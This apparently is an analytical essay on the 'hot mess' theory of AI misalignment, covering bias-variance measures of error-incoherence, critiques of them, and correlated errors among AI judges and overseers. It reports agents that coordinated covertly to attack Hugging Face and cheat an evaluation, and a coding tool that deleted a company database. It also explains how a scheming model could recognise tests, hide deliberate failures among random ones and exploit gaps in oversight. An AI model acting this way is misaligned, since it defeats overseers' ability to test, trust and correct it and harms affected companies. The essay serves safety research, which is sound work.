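*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume instead that a system much more intelligent than people would also pursue a single goal much more consistently than they do. People, however, are intelligent and often undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own, and that small changes in the prompt or the random seed often change what they do.

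He tested the idea with a small survey. Four volunteers listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. One group ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains their behaviour. Neither group knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

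Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The volunteers all knew him and had similar backgrounds, and those who ranked coherence disagreed widely. He also pointed out that an intelligent agent may look incoherent only because observers don't understand its plans.

### Bias, variance and a worked example

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They run one model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is the spread of the results around their average:

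- error = bias² + variance
- error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its results are right on average and all the error comes from variation between runs.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of runs. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the target is 1 and the average is 0.8. The bias is 0.2, so the squared bias is 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The error is their sum, 0.20, and the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. A second model is always right on four questions out of five and always wrong on the fifth. Its average error is also 0.20, but its error-incoherence is 0%.

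For a single yes-or-no question, error-incoherence is always 1 − q, where q is the chance of a wrong answer. A model that rarely gets a question wrong therefore has high error-incoherence on it, whatever the reason for its failures.

Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to models trained repeatedly from scratch. Hägele and colleagues use one trained model and vary only the random choices it makes while writing an answer and, on some tasks, the examples in the prompt. If training gave the model an unintended goal, any effects of that goal on the measured results that were the same in every run would count as bias.

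### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample.

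Their most robust finding is that, on all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

The effect of model size on consistency depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, they became less consistent because variance fell more slowly than bias, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent in larger Gemma 3 models, but not in larger Llama 3 models.

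In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They found that larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, and concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging E answers from o4-mini divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. In the 80% example, an average of four answers would have a variance of 0.04, equal to its squared bias, so error-incoherence would fall to 50%. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because an AI usually can't undo an action and try again.

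### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it would almost never fail. The measure would also rate a broken model that gave the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or rose with model size. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

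In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher distinguished this from consistency within a single run, which the paper doesn't measure. The difference matters for safety because a model that carried out a different harmful plan in each run, and followed each plan competently to the end, could still have high error-incoherence.

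Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written too hastily. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper itself, arguing that increasing intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent and that the effect of task length is very robust. He also thought measured trends were a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

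RobertM's most serious objection is that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because consistently causing an outcome that people don't want counts as bias. That is true only if the measurements include cases where the schemer acts on its goal. A schemer would answer science questions as well as it could, so its errors on them would be ordinary mistakes. Nobody could infer from the inconsistency of those errors what the schemer would do once it believed that nobody could stop it.

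*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* accepts that answers vary more when models reason for longer, but questions the explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible. The experiments don't rule out that longer attempts give more varied answers because of the questions themselves, and not because long reasoning makes the model less coherent.

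### What a clean test would prove

Suppose a model fails with the same probability on every trial, the trials are independent, and a developer sees no failures in 3,000 of them. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so the same confidence in a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials.

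Repeating the same prompts provides less evidence than testing new ones. If the developer runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the prompt, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%.

If the model can choose when to fail, testing may not bound its failure rate in use. A model that recognises every test can pass all 3,000 trials and then fail every real job. Suppose instead that it recognises 99% of tests, independently from trial to trial, and treats the rest as real work. Its failure rate in testing is then a hundredth of its rate in use, so a bound of 0.1% in testing implies a bound of 10% in use. But the developer would have to know the 99% figure, and a model that hides its intentions might hide this ability too.

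Sohl-Dickstein's essay similarly argues that incoherent behaviour would be obvious throughout development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with what people wanted.

### What a majority vote would add

Independent failures would also make low-effort oversight more reliable. If three checkers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the checkers always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single checker.

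A developer who mainly fears missing a dangerous action could let any one checker block an action. If three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three would miss the same dangerous action only 0.1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they would still miss 10%. Three independent checkers that each wrongly block 10% of safe actions would together block about 27% of safe actions.

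High error-incoherence doesn't guarantee these gains. Suppose a model is always right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 20%. It is wrong 10% of the time, and half of its error is variance. A majority vote over three runs leaves the error rate at 10%, because the majority of three guesses is still wrong half the time. If the model instead had a 10% chance of error on every question, the vote would reduce its error rate to 2.8%. Developers therefore need to know how errors are distributed over questions as well as how much they vary between runs.

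### Different models often make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, so developers who use models from different companies may not get independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection of 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

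Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers, and found that a grader tended to overrate weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. An AI overseer would approve flawed work for the same reason.

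*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of models provides. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means uncorrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the panel is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6.

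The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely ahead of the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these may not be clear mistakes, since Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But the amount of human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%.

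Newer models come closer to the three-checker example. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the judges were right 92% of the time on average. Their error correlation was 0.56, which made the three worth 1.41 independent judges. For this panel, the last column of the table below assumes that the judges are equally accurate and err independently.

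| Panel | Task | Average judge | Majority | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | relations between sentences | 68% | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Three models (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench | 92% | 93.3% | 98.2% |
| Three models (Hossain and colleagues) | safety preferences | 71% | 68.0% | 79.6% |

On RewardBench, voting reduced the error rate from about 8% to 6.7%. It would have reduced it to 1.8% if the judges' errors had been independent. On the safety preferences, the majority vote did worse than the average judge.

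Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between strong and weak judges, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five weaker models to six of the strongest made the panel equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, up from 1.88. But the weaker models made more mistakes, and the combined panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, still below the three models' 93.3%.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes in specialised work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

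Different models can make the same errors without sharing a goal. Similar training data could cause this, just as a confusing question can cause errors in most runs of one model. Models can also share errors when error-incoherence is high, because that measure compares repeated runs of one model, not different models. Most of these studies used short questions, while Hägele and colleagues found the least consistent errors in long attempts. Errors on long tasks may therefore be less correlated across models, but none of these studies measured that.

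### Agents that acted together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), provides the strongest recent evidence that unintended behaviour can be coherent. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

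Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, describes how the agents coordinated over several days to get credit for cheating in an evaluation. Random errors don't produce days of joint work toward one goal. The agents also violated the majority-vote calculation's assumption of independence, since one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others.

Not all the agents behaved the same way, and the published findings include at least one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. If we count each agent as one run of a task in which the right result was to stay out, 58% of the runs failed, and the formula above gives an error-incoherence of 42%. The formula doesn't properly apply here because the agents influenced one another, but the example illustrates that variance can make up a large share of the error even in a coordinated attack.

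The incident is weaker evidence for deceptive alignment. Training rewards something close to getting credit in an evaluation, so the agents may have been pursuing that aim by unacceptable means without any hidden long-term goal. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into a failure to learn the training objective and a mismatch between that objective and what people want. They expect the mismatch to dominate when developers specify objectives badly, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one.

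The investigation was also brief, with three investigators working at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Without such investigations, nobody can say what share of serious failures is coherent.

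### Whether longer tasks select for consistency

Several commenters on RobertM's post found the hot mess hypothesis hard to reconcile with what AI companies are trying to build. The companies want agents that can pursue a long-term goal without losing track of it, and they train and select models for this ability.

Even rare random mistakes make an agent likely to fail at long tasks. If a task has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, an agent will succeed only 13% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to make such a mistake on only about one step in 1,900, or learn to notice and correct its mistakes. Training that rewards success on long tasks therefore favours agents that can reliably carry out long plans.

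Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies are reducing the total number of errors without putting meaningful pressure on the split between bias and variance. A better model will pursue its training objective more consistently, but the paper is about the cases where it still fails. As training removes errors of both kinds, the remaining ones could be mostly random.

This reply is convincing for mistakes that lower the reward. It is less convincing for unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward, because training makes that behaviour more reliable. Skills such as remembering a plan and recovering from setbacks should also help an agent pursue a goal that nobody intended. Measurements of agents' ordinary mistakes don't show whether they acquire such goals.

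The existing measurements are also becoming dated. Hägele and colleagues tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025, and they stopped each software task after an hour or 250 messages, whereas the OpenAI agents worked together for days. A useful experiment would repeat the measurements on successive models, using tasks that last days, and compare errors within each run as well as between runs.

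### Why random failure can still be catastrophic

An AI that passes all 3,000 trials of a test could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million jobs, and in a high-stakes setting one failure may be too many. Hägele and colleagues compare incoherent failures to industrial accidents and imagine an AI that lets a nuclear plant melt down because it gets distracted by French poetry. They also cite a real case, in which an AI coding tool deleted a software company's database in 2025.

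An incoherent system can still be effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With invented numbers, an agent that has 10 units of capability and applies 80% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one that has 100 units and applies 30% has an effectiveness of 30. The second agent is less coherent but almost four times as effective. One commenter on RobertM's post made a similar point about Google, which is probably less coherent than it was with ten employees but can do far more.

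People often harm less intelligent animals while pursuing conflicting aims. One commenter discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* restated its argument as implying that more powerful agents can't harm weaker ones, which this example shows is false. In *Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"*, Jakub proposes asking how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is.

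A system can also be inconsistent on average and strategic in a few cases. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a random error on each of a million yes-or-no decisions, so its error-incoherence is 99.0%. If it instead always gives the wrong answer on the ten decisions that matter most to some hidden goal, its error-incoherence falls only to 98.9%. The measure weights every error equally, so ten deliberate errors among about 10,000 random ones barely change it.

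The random errors would also make the deliberate ones harder to notice. A developer who sees a wrong answer from a usually reliable system has reason to investigate, but one who sees a hundred every day may assume the next is another accident. Shlegeris's distinction applies here because even a few gaps in oversight are dangerous if the model looks for them on the occasions when it is strategic. A developer who wanted to rely on randomness would need evidence of how the model behaves on those occasions, and average performance on ordinary tasks provides very little.
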